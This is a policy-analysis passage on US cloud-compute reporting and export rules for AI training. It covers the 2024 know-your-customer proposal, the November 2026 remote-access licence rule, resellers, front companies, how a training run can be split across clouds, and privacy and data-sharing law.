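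The threshold covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three sites. No single site comes near the threshold, but together they provide 14.2 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked. It probably doesn't need one if it runs them as separate businesses with separate networks. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest, and expects the aggregation rules to attract comments.

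It is also unclear whether the operator has to add up the computing power it provides to different customers. The Bureau's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's account refers to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s in one building, the data centre provides them with 15.8 million TPP in total, but none of them has more than 3.2 million. Counting them together would require a licence even though no single customer has much computing power. It would also make it harder for a developer to avoid the licence requirement by splitting its order among five front companies.

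### A licence file is not a training report

Selat Compute is an invented company in the Malaysian state of Johor. It has owned 4,000 H100s since 2025 and rents 500 of them, or 7.9 million TPP, to a company registered in Singapore. In March 2027 the customer asks for 900, or 14.2 million TPP. Before Selat agrees, it has to find out who ultimately owns the customer. If the customer belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which in turn belongs to a listed company headquartered in Hangzhou, Selat needs a licence.

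The Bureau expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. For Selat, this resembles the customer identification that the 2024 proposal would have required of American providers. Commerce has in effect extended know-your-customer checks to foreign clouds that buy American chips, which the 2024 proposal could not do. But the checks have a narrower purpose, because Selat only has to establish whether a large customer's parent is in one of the listed countries, and can stop if it clearly is not.

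The two schemes produce quite different records.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US cloud providers, including their foreign branches | Whoever exports or transfers the chips, including foreign data-centre owners |
| Customers covered | All foreign persons | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 |
| What sets it off | A deal that could lead to training a large model | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
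| When Commerce hears | Within 15 days of the deal | Before the chips ship or their use changes |
| What Commerce receives | Estimated operations, dates and the customer's details | A licence application |
| Status in December 2026 | Never finalized | In force |

The Bureau avoided the hardest problem in the 2024 draft by using access as its trigger. Selat can count the chips in a contract, whereas the draft would have required an American provider to judge what its customer might train on them. However, the licence file has no record of training runs. It can show that a customer had permission to use 900 H100s in Johor, but another source would have to show whether the customer used them to train one model, train ten, or serve a chatbot.

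The file still has some value as a cross-check. Most Chinese developers make no declaration to an American authority, but one that sells a large model in the EU has to tell the European Commission how many operations it used to train the model. Over a year, 900 H100s can carry out at most about 2.8 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers. If Selat's customer declares 1.2 × 10^25, the chips would have run at 43 percent of that maximum, which is plausible. If it declares 8 × 10^25, it can't have trained the model on these chips alone, even with 8-bit numbers, and Commerce might ask where the other chips were.

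A licence caps the chips a customer may use, so a developer that reports more training than those chips could do must have had additional chips. A report below that level doesn't show that the developer understated its training, because the customer may have rented less than the licence allowed or left the chips idle. The comparison would also require the Commission to see the American file, or Commerce to see the European notification.

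Commerce could improve on this without writing another rule. Export licences often come with conditions, and the Bureau decides these applications case by case, so it could require operators to report each licensed customer's chip-hours every quarter and ask for utilisation and network records. An operator that wants more American chips would have a strong incentive to comply. The reports would come from cloud companies that the 2024 proposal could not have reached. They would cover only customers with parents in the listed countries, so they would miss French, Indian, Emirati and American developers.

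### Early effects

The rule has support in Congress. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as welcoming it for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it didn't write.

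Businesses reacted within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. The firm had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent about 480,000 chips for a year, or 96,000 for five years. Some of the business may only be waiting for licences, and the total probably includes more than chip rental.

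These losses are weak evidence of how customers would respond to a reporting rule, because a customer can still train its model after being reported but can't train in a data centre that fails to get a licence. The November rule is less strict than the blanket ban that Egan and Heim opposed in 2023, but SemiAnalysis expects a result similar to the one they feared. It thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models.

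They would have the chips to do it. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. The United States also allows some sales. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of exports to China of chips rated below 21,000 TPP, which includes Nvidia's H200. Commerce can at least threaten a data centre in Johor, but if a training run moved from there to Inner Mongolia, Commerce would have no practical way of getting the records.

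To discourage foreign governments from tolerating evasion, the Bureau says it will watch for those that do and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip licences. This might help with enforcement in Malaysia or Indonesia, which want the investment, but it does not help in China.

### The chips at home

The November rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. Its licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, not to chips shipped within the United States. A Chinese developer that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia would need no licence under this rule, although other export controls might apply if the work had a military purpose. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks for such a customer and, for a large enough run, a training report. Because Commerce never finalized it, US rules are now stricter for Chinese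 customers of data centres in Malaysia than for Chinese customers of data centres in the United States.

Congress could change that with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that Commerce could control foreigners' remote access to sensitive items without having to identify a transfer of chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse.

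The Act would give the November rule a stronger legal basis. Commerce issued the rule under the 2018 law, which let it skip the usual notice and comment, as Johnson reports. But that law was written mainly to cover exports of things, and a data centre operator facing the loss of a large customer has a strong incentive to argue that renting out a chip isn't an export. Explicit power over remote access would weaken that argument and let Commerce cover chips in Virginia as well as in Johor. It would still only be a power to license access, so Commerce would have to make reporting a condition of the licence to learn what a customer trained.

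## Resellers, front companies and work split between clouds

The 2024 proposal did place duties on one kind of foreign cloud company, the reseller that rents computing from an American provider and rents it on. Commerce had little direct hold over such companies, so the draft worked through their contracts. The American provider would have had to impose the duties on its foreign resellers and stop serving those that ignored them. (A reseller in the United States counted as a US provider and would have reported to Commerce itself.)

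### From the customer to Commerce

Suppose Levanter, an invented reseller in Malta, has an account with a US provider. On 1 June it signs a contract with Bosfor, an invented AI developer in Istanbul, for a training run large enough to be reportable. Levanter has 15 days, until 16 June, to send the provider a report with the same contents as the provider's own reports. The provider must pass it on to Commerce within 30 days of the contract, by 1 July. If Commerce asks a question on 6 July, the provider has 15 days, until 21 July, to answer. Often only Bosfor will know the answer, so in that time the question has to go through the provider and Levanter to Bosfor, and the answer has to come back the same way.

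The first two deadlines can conflict. A reseller's 15 days can start when it learns that a transaction is reportable, but the provider's 30 days for passing the report on run only from the transaction. If Levanter first realises on 20 July what Bosfor's contract is for, its report is due on 4 August, more than a month after the provider's deadline. Commerce would presumably not punish the provider for passing the report on late. Starting the provider's 30 days when it receives the reseller's report would solve the problem.

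If the provider finds evidence that Levanter has failed to report, it must tell Levanter and ask for written proof that it has complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence shows that Levanter still isn't complying, the provider must suspend service until Levanter gives adequate assurances. The draft sets no deadline for any of these steps, so a 90-day training run could easily finish before service is suspended. The draft is stricter about identity checks. A provider that knows a reseller hasn't fixed a faulty customer identification program must end the relationship within 30 days. A provider would also be reluctant to suspend a large reseller, because it would lose revenue and cut off the reseller's other customers, who may have done nothing wrong.

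The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was "unable to estimate" the number of foreign resellers these rules would have covered, because providers treat that information as confidential. For its cost estimates, it assumed that about half of US providers had at least one. The draft would have helped by requiring each provider to list all its foreign resellers every year, but the lists would probably have left out companies that don't deal directly with a US provider.

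### Where the chain breaks

Suppose Levanter sells to a smaller reseller in Cyprus, which sells to Bosfor. Levanter must identify the Cypriot company and its owners, but the draft doesn't require Levanter to make that company check its own customers or report their training runs. Commerce could argue that the Cypriot company is a foreign reseller too, because the definition in AGORA's copy of the draft covers any foreign person who has opened an account to resell computing and doesn't specify who the account must be with. But the Bureau's explanation refers to an account with a US provider. The duty to impose the rules also falls on that provider, which has no contract with the Cypriot company and may not know it exists.

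Commerce could fix this by requiring every reseller to impose the same terms on its own resellers. European data-protection law similarly requires a company that handles personal data for another to bind its subcontractors to the same duties. But each extra reseller would add delay. If each had 15 days to pass on a report, one that went through three resellers would take up to 45 days to reach the provider.

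Even with one reseller, the reseller and the cloud provider might each know too little to report a training run. Levanter knows its customer is an AI developer but doesn't run the machines, so it has no power or network readings. The provider has those readings, but the only customer it knows of is Levanter. If Levanter's account covers 50,000 chips, the provider can't tell from the invoice whether they serve one customer or 40. Both companies could honestly say they had no knowledge of a reportable training run.

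The draft partly covers this case. Levanter is itself a foreign person, so a provider that notices one enormous job in Levanter's account would arguably have to report it as a transaction with Levanter. The report wouldn't identify Levanter's customer, but Commerce could then ask Levanter for the name, because the draft lets it request information about a reseller's business. This works only if the provider looks at its readings, which the draft doesn't require.

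The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the trade group that called the training reports unworkable, also argued that the draft ignored who holds customer information. Often only the reseller deals with the customer and collects payment, so the company that owns the servers has no reason to know the customer's name or card number. Resellers guard their customer lists closely, and the coalition said having to share them with a supplier would cause "significant commercial harm".

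This seems overstated for identity checks, because the draft lets resellers run their own programs and keep their own records. The coalition has a point about training reports, since the form contains the customer's name, owners and payment details and goes through a supplier that might like to win the customer for itself. Levanter could encrypt those details so that only Commerce could read them, but it would have to leave the number of chips and the dates readable so the provider could compare them with its own records.

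The coalition also wanted Commerce to count an account as a reseller's only if the provider had expressly authorised resale. Providers would then not be responsible for resale they never agreed to. But unauthorised resellers would be treated as ordinary customers with no duty to identify anyone, so a developer that wants to stay hidden would probably prefer to use them.

### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

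The best-documented purchases through resellers come from China, where state bodies publish their tender documents. For *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, Reuters reviewed more than 50 such documents from the year to August 2024 and found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services and went through Chinese intermediaries.

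One of them was Shenzhen University. According to a tender document from March 2024, it paid a company called Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon account that gave it access to servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The United States had banned exports of both chips to China, but renting them over the internet did not break any American rule at the time.

At $3 per chip-hour, this amount would rent one eight-chip server for about seven weeks. If the chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, they would carry out about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or 1/7,500 of the 10^26 threshold in Order 14110. No plausible training-report rule would have covered so small a purchase.

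Under a KYC duty, Amazon or Yunda might have recorded the university's use of the account. If Yunda had declared itself a reseller, Amazon would have had to list it with Commerce and make sure that Yunda identified its customers. Yunda's files would then have contained the university's name, address, means of payment and login records. If Yunda had opened the account as an ordinary customer and handed it over, Amazon's file would have named only Yunda, although the login records might have helped identify the university. If a foreign subsidiary of Amazon had supplied the account, the draft rule might not have applied at all.

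KYC would not have stopped the purchase, because the draft does not forbid providers to serve Chinese universities. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict accounts only over hacking. This is also an easy case for an identity check, because the university openly published what it bought and from whom.

Two other tenders reveal more about training. In March 2024, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. A computing company in Hefei won the contract, but the documents don't name the cloud provider, and Reuters could not identify it. In 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, 4,000 A100s could carry out about 4 × 10^24 operations, about two-fifths of the EU's threshold for the largest models. Their combined TPP is about 20 million, so a foreign data centre that provided them today would need a licence under the November 2026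 rule. But the chips may just as well have been in China, in which case no American provider was involved.

The other tender shows why procurement papers are poor evidence of what a customer used. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an Amazon account that, according to its tender, would give access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. At $3 per chip-hour, that money would rent 4,000 chips for about an hour. Amazon told Reuters that most of the money went on skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. If so, Amazon could trace what the college had used even though the sale went through an intermediary.

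### How well identity checks withstand front companies

A developer that wanted to hide could rent through a front company. The simplest kind is a shell company, which has no staff or business of its own. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily someone can buy an untraceable one. In about 2010 and 2011, they posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. They wrote to most of the firms twice, at least three months apart. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. International rules require such firms to identify a company's real owner.

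Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give the results, including those for the United States.

| Response | All countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 2,336 |
| Refusal | 747 | 324 |
| Offer that required identity documents | 1,418 | 62 |
| Offer that required none | 616 | 274 |
| Total emails | 7,146 | 2,996 |

Twenty-two percent of all replies offered a company without asking for any identification. According to a BYU News press release, nearly half of the firms failed to collect the required documents, which seems to include those that would accept an uncertified copy. Most American firms ignored the emails, perhaps because many serve only domestic clients. Among those that made an offer, 82 percent asked for no documents, compared with 20 percent in the rest of the world. Firms in offshore tax havens did better than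 those in rich countries.

The American result matters most for a cloud rule, because the 2024 proposal exempts accounts whose customer and beneficial owners are all US persons. A foreign developer using an American shell company would escape both the identity rules and the training reports if the provider accepted a false statement about the company's ownership. The proposal requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, but doesn't specify what that involves.

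*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also tested whether reminding firms of the rules would help, using 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Randomly chosen emails mentioned the international standards, possible penalties or proper conduct. This made little difference except in tax havens, where firms responded to mentions of international law. Official grades for each country's laws were also a poor guide to what its firms did. The grade for the rule on beneficial ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation.

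Governments tightened their ownership rules over the following decade, but a second round of the experiment in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that met with full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley, Gullo and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the two rounds covered different firms. They also point out that the new public registers of owners did not verify entries, such as the British register's listing for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

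In November 2025, Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities. In March of that year, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. A cloud provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware company therefore has no complete official list to check and depends largely on what the customer provides.

Banks are a closer model for cloud providers, since the 2024 proposal borrowed its checks from them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed real shell companies and used them to request accounts from internationally connected banks around the world. Some of the companies looked likely to be involved in corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they treated the two groups almost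 alike. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which suggests that the banks were following routines rather than weighing risk against profit. If banks still fail to single out risky customers after decades of rules and large fines, cloud providers would probably do no better at first.

These experiments measured replies to emails, and a bank might ask harder questions before it opens an account. A shell company can cost a few hundred dollars, but one with no staff, product or history would look odd ordering $100 million of chips. It would also need someone who understood the job to work with the provider's engineers. A real business with its own engineers would make a much more convincing front. A provider is more likely to notice such a front if it asks where the money comes from and what the customer intends to build, as well as asking for a passport.

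A developer trying to hide behind another firm also needs to find only one that is lax. If each firm has a 10 percent chance of agreeing and the firms decide independently, a developer that approaches ten has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one to agree. Finding and cutting off the worst resellers would therefore help more than rules that make the average reseller more careful.

### Three providers and no report

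A customer that gives every cloud provider its real name can still go unreported if it splits its work between several. Under the draft, the duty to report applies to each transaction separately, and no clause requires anyone to add up what a customer rents from different companies.

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations. Bosfor rents 3,500 H100 chips from each of three providers, one after another, for 30 days each. It saves its partly trained model at the end of each rental and continues training on the next cluster.

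| Provider | Ceiling with 16-bit numbers | At 40 percent utilisation | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | None |
| Second | 9.0 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | None |
| Third | 9.0 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | None |
| Total | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | None |

Each provider could calculate that its own cluster stayed below the threshold even at full speed, yet the whole run exceeded it. A provider that knew of the earlier rentals might have to report, since its contract would result in a large model. But Bosfor has no duty to mention them, and a provider can't tell from the size of the saved model how much computing went into it.

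Splitting a run across three clouds at the same time is harder, because chips training one model together must exchange data constantly, and the links between companies' data centres are slower than the links inside one. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, since one cloud can generate the model's attempts at tasks while another updates the model.

A developer can split its work between clouds without bad intentions. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer may also switch providers when a contract ends or another provider offers a better price.

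The November 2026 export rule leaves a similar gap, because it counts only what one data centre or a linked group provides. A Chinese developer could rent 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and have almost 24 million TPP in total, although each operator stayed below the threshold of 12 million. (A reseller in between should make no difference if the operator knows about the final customer, since Morrison Foerster's summary speaks of computing provided "to or for" restricted companies.)

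### Adding up usage in one place

Antitrust law discourages providers from telling each other what their customers rent, but each could report to a single authority. Every quarter, a provider would report how many hours each customer had used each type of chip and name the customer's ultimate parent. The authority would keep a running total for each parent across all providers and ask questions when the total passed the threshold.

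Providers would have to report much smaller customers than under the 2024 draft. If they reported only customers above 10^25 operations, the authority would have nothing to add up in Bosfor's case. A lower reporting floor makes splitting harder but means that more customers are reported. The table assumes H100s at 40 percent utilisation and $3 per chip-hour.

| Reporting floor | Chip-hours | Customer's bill | Accounts needed to reach 10^25 unreported |
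|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 7 million | $21 million | 2 |
| 10^24 operations | 700,000 | $2.1 million | 11 |
| 10^23 operations | 70,000 | $210,000 | 101 |

A floor of 10^23 would include many universities and start-ups that will never train a large model. The middle row looks like a reasonable compromise, because few honest customers of that size would mind one more line on a form, and a dishonest customer would find it slow and expensive to manage 11 separate rentals.

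The authority also has to decide which customers' usage to count together. The draft's definition of a beneficial owner would work badly, because it would treat three unrelated start-ups as a single developer if one investor held 30 percent of each. Grouping companies by the parent that controls them avoids this. Many companies already have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators use and that can be linked to a parent company. Commerce could require one from every customer above the floor, though the companies themselves supply most of the information about their parents.

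Resellers create a risk of counting the same work twice. If the provider reports all the chips in Levanter's account and Levanter reports Bosfor's share, the authority must not add the two together. It should take the number of chip-hours from whoever runs the machines and use the reseller's report only to divide those hours among customers. The authority could then see any hours that Levanter can't assign to a customer.

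Even with pooling, three front companies with three false owners would appear as three small customers. But the authority could notice links that no single provider can see, such as the same bank account paying all three bills or the same internet addresses in all three sets of logins. The 2024 draft would have required collecting both kinds of data, but only for foreign customers.

The total, like any single provider's figure, would include work other than training. But an official could compare it with everything the developer says it trained that year across all clouds.

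Most of the work would have to be automated. If 5,000 customers exceeded the floor, an illustrative number, quarterly reports would produce 20,000 records a year. At the 20 hours per notification that the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed in 2024, reviewing them all would take 400,000 hours and cost about $41 million. A computer can add up the reported usage, so officials would need to examine only the few totals near the threshold. Providers would have to agree on common formats and keep ownership information up to date for thousands of customers. The authority would also hold a file showing how much computing every significant AI company rents, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies.

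The ban on structuring in banking suggests a further ban on splitting training runs to avoid a report. The 2024 draft's definition of a transaction mentions arrangements designed to evade the rules, but only those that evade section 7.307, on accounts restricted because of hacking. Commerce would have to add section 7.308 to that definition to cover a developer that splits a training run so that nobody reports it.

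## Privacy, trade secrets and sharing reports between governments

Almost every improvement to a cloud report gives an authority more information about the provider's customers. US law treats that information differently depending on what it shows. Account and billing records show who the customer is and what it bought. Technical usage data, such as utilisation, power and network readings, shows how hard the chips worked and in what pattern. Content is the customer's code, training data and model weights. A cross-check needs billing records and some usage data, but almost never content.

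### Account and billing records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but under the third-party doctrine it generally doesn't protect information that someone has voluntarily given to a company. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't protect the phone numbers a man had dialled, because the phone company received and recorded them for its own business. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, reasons that a record of how much computing a customer bought is similar, so the amendment probably doesn't protect it either.

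The bigger obstacle is a federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argue that the 2024 proposal would have required providers to break it. Salgado used to direct law enforcement matters at Google, and Litt was the top lawyer in the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. The Act covers companies that offer "computer storage or processing services" to the public, which is very close to the draft's definition of a cloud provider. It bars them from giving the government information about a customer without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies, such as a life-threatening emergency.

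Commerce based the draft on emergency powers that Congress granted in 1977. A general law doesn't normally override a later and more specific one, and Congress could have added an exception for national emergencies but didn't. According to Salgado and Litt, Commerce never mentioned the conflict. The privacy group Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) and the software trade body SIIA (2024) raised the same objection. The privacy group added that the government may need a court order, not just a subpoena, to get the internet addresses in the training report. A judge can grant that order only on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation, which a routine training report doesn't provide.

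The objection looks right for the draft as Commerce wrote it, but customer consent offers a way around it. A rule could require providers to rent large clusters only to customers that agree to the reports in their contracts. Courts disagree about whether people consent to searches by clicking through terms of service they haven't read. A developer whose lawyers negotiate a $100 million contract could not plausibly claim it missed the clause, though it could argue that it had no real choice if every provider had to include one. Amending the Act would be safer than relying on consent.

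Providers also have Fourth Amendment rights in their own records, which makes the case against routine reporting stronger than the third-party doctrine suggests. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data about its hosts every month, because the law probably violated the company's rights. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that a hotel must be able to contest a demand for its guest register before being penalized for refusing. A training report would be easier to defend than the Airbnb law because it would cover a handful of very large customers instead of every host in a city. Commerce could strengthen its position further by letting providers challenge a demand before they have to comply.

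### Technical usage data

Lu puts usage logs in the same category as purchases, because providers already keep them to run their services. In the main opposing precedent, Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone company's location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life and partly because people can't really avoid carrying a phone. Lu suggests the same reasoning could apply to cloud computing as more people and companies come to depend on it.

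That is hard to argue for chip-hours, which show what a company bought and very little about anyone's life. It is easier to argue for detailed readings. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city carried out a search, though a reasonable one, when its meters recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. A data centre isn't a home, but power readings frequent enough to reveal a training run also show what is happening inside. A court would probably let an authority collect them, but the outcome is less certain than for invoices.

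The Fourth Amendment limits the government, so it covers a search by a private company only if the company is acting for the government. Most of the case law on this concerns images of child sexual abuse. US law requires internet companies to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. A federal appeals court therefore held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for such images. Lu concludes that the 2024 draft would have been consistent with the amendment for the same reason, since it required providers to report what they knew but didn't require them to monitor anyone.

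This also made the draft weak as a cross-check. A rule requiring providers to run a classifier on every large customer's readings would find more hidden training runs, but a customer could more easily argue that the provider was searching on the government's orders. An authority could reduce that risk by asking only for readings that providers already take for maintenance and running the classifier itself, but more of the customer's data would then leave the provider.

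### Code, data and model weights

Many large customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. Lu argues that this gives them a reasonable expectation of privacy in data stored on someone else's machine, much as locking a briefcase protects its contents. No court seems to have settled the question for cloud data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create Fourth Amendment rights. On his view, an encrypted file is like a letter in a foreign language, which the government may translate if it lawfully has the letter. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language but only someone with the key can read an encrypted file, and that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data since Kerr wrote. Lu's position seems stronger for customers that hold their own keys.

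A Fourth Amendment claim is weaker for the foreign customers that the 2024 draft covered. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico. The government could argue that it also doesn't protect a developer in Shanghai with no other connection to the United States. That case would differ, because the developer's data might be stored in Virginia. The argument would not work against American developers such as OpenAI.

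Even a lawful report might not entitle officials to look further. Suppose a provider's software flags a job as suspicious, nobody at the provider examines it, and an official then opens the customer's files without a warrant. In the child-abuse cases, two federal appeals courts held that officials who did something similar went beyond the company's search, while two others allowed it. An authority that receives only chip-hours and power readings avoids this problem because it has no files to open.

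### Forced speech

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, but courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose facts. Under a test from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, the government may require a commercial disclosure that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects that requiring reports of a customer's name, payment details and amount of computing used would pass this test.

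The draft also asked providers to judge whether a model had capabilities that "could be used" for hacking. This would require them to give an opinion about someone else's unfinished product, and Lu thinks courts might examine such a requirement more strictly. A numerical threshold would remove this problem along with the practical ones.

Providers could object that the lenient test applies to advertising and similar commercial speech, not to reports to the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But those reports would have contained the companies' views on a contested subject. A report limited to measurements, such as the number of chips in a contract, would not, so the ruling doesn't seem to threaten it.

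An order to decrypt customers' work would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge. Lu argues that it would force providers to write code that contradicts their own privacy promises, and that courts have treated some code as speech. Several scholars take the opposing view that a decryption tool performs a function and expresses nothing. Apple and the FBI fought over the question in 2016, but the FBI got into the iPhone at issue by another method before a court resolved it. Cross-checking the size of training runs doesn't require decryption, so a reporting rule could prohibit decryption orders.

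### What customers don't want to disclose

The Center for Democracy & Technology worries mainly about individuals' privacy. To prove that someone is a US person, a provider might ask for a passport or green card and keep a copy in case of an audit. Its customers include journalists and dissidents, and a store of these copies would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. The group proposed that providers destroy the documents promptly after checking them, and keep less information about foreign customers for a shorter time. Neither change would harm a cross-check, which needs a company's name and hardly anything about its staff.

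The same reasoning resolves much of the conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR protects data about people, so it generally doesn't cover a company's chip-hours, but it does cover the names of beneficial owners and the IP addresses of individual engineers. It also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and often to delete what they no longer use, which is hard to reconcile with keeping every foreign customer's login IP addresses for two years after the account closes.

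The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had tried to write the rule so that the information was either not protected by such laws or covered by an exemption. That reply was too hasty, because under the GDPR a legal duty justifies handling personal data only if the duty comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American rule wouldn't be enough. A provider would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the individual's. A report that identified the customer by a company code and left personal details with the provider would mostly avoid the issue.

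Developers have more to fear from disclosing the parts of the report that would be most useful. Anyone who knows the date and size of a large training run can guess when the company will release its next model and how much it is spending. That information could move the share price of a listed company such as Anthropic, so officials who see the reports would need the same trading restrictions as the company's staff. Developers sometimes publish figures, as Anthropic's chief architect did for most of its 2026 models, but a rough figure after release is much less sensitive than an exact one before training starts.

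Existing law gives confidential business information some protection. As Commerce noted in the Federal Register (2024) when it revised a related rule, federal employees who leak it face criminal penalties, and the Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for it. An authority could also delay its access. The provider could lodge an encrypted report when the run begins, and the authority could open it six months later or when the developer files its declaration, whichever comes first. The record would still date from before any dispute, but the authority would get no warning of a dangerous run while it could still intervene.

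Providers could also report the size of a run less precisely, and reporting it in bands seems a good compromise. Polderlicht, the invented Dutch developer, rented enough chips for about 4.9 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation and declared 4.3 × 10^25. A threshold-only report would state that the run exceeded 10^25. That would show that Polderlicht had to notify the European Commission, but it would also be consistent with a false declaration of 1.1 × 10^25. If reports used bands that double in size, the provider would report a run of between 4 and 8 × 10^25 operations. This would contradict the false declaration, even with the Commission's 30 percent tolerance, and a competitor that saw the report would still not learn the exact size.

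Heim and colleagues suggest a more private alternative, in which providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Honest developers' figures would then stay with the provider. But the provider would have to make the kind of judgement that raises First Amendment problems, and a provider that owns part of its customer has a financial reason not to become suspicious.

### Sending a report abroad

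The AI Office in Brussels has Polderlicht's declaration, while Commerce would have the cloud report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of information* (2021) is the closest thing to a rule on whether Commerce could share that report, though it covers Commerce's reviews of foreign technology in American supply chains. It lets the Secretary give unpublished information to a government body of a US "ally or partner", but only on request and only as far as national security requires.

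The sharing clause applies to information that companies file under the same part of the regulations. The 2024 draft of the cloud rule would have gone in that part, but Commerce moved the supply-chain rules to a different part six months later. A final cloud rule would therefore need its own sharing clause or need to be in the same part as the existing one. With the same clause, Commerce could probably send the AI Office a report on a model that might help with cyberattacks. Sending one just so the AI Office could check a number on an EU form would be harder to justify. The clause also requires a request, but this is a smaller problem because the AI Office could make a standing request for reports on all undeclared runs by European developers.

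The supply-chain rule also allows disclosure to third parties if "a party to a transaction" consents. The AI Office could therefore ask every developer that notifies it to consent in advance to the release of its cloud reports. An honest developer would lose little by agreeing, and a refusal would be a reason to look more closely. Sharing information in the other direction would be harder, because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that adequately protects it.

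An international body isn't part of an allied government, so sharing with one would need consent or another legal basis. Congress has provided such a basis for chemical companies' confidential business information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the US government gives this information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, and to other member states as the treaty provides. The underlying statute, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, also requires agencies to share the information with each other for enforcement. Trade secrets are therefore not an absolute barrier to sharing, but in this case sharing required a treaty and a statute.

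To avoid much of this, Heim and colleagues propose that providers send reports on customers in an allied country to that country's government, on condition that it exchanges some information with the United States. Polderlicht's provider would then report to the Dutch government or the AI Office. The same European authority could hold both the report and the declaration, and European law could provide the justification that the GDPR requires.

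This arrangement also fits the Stored Communications Act well. The Act restricts when providers can give account and usage records to a "governmental entity", which it defines as a US federal, state or local agency. It doesn't stop an American provider from giving those records to a foreign government, though it does protect content. But if the foreign government routinely passed the reports to Commerce, customers could argue that Commerce was using an ally to get round the Act.

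A political weakness of reporting to the home government is that a government that has spent heavily on a national AI company may not want to discover that the company broke the rules. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that states would be tempted to misuse the information. They cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence agencies, and surveillance orders in 2022 that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

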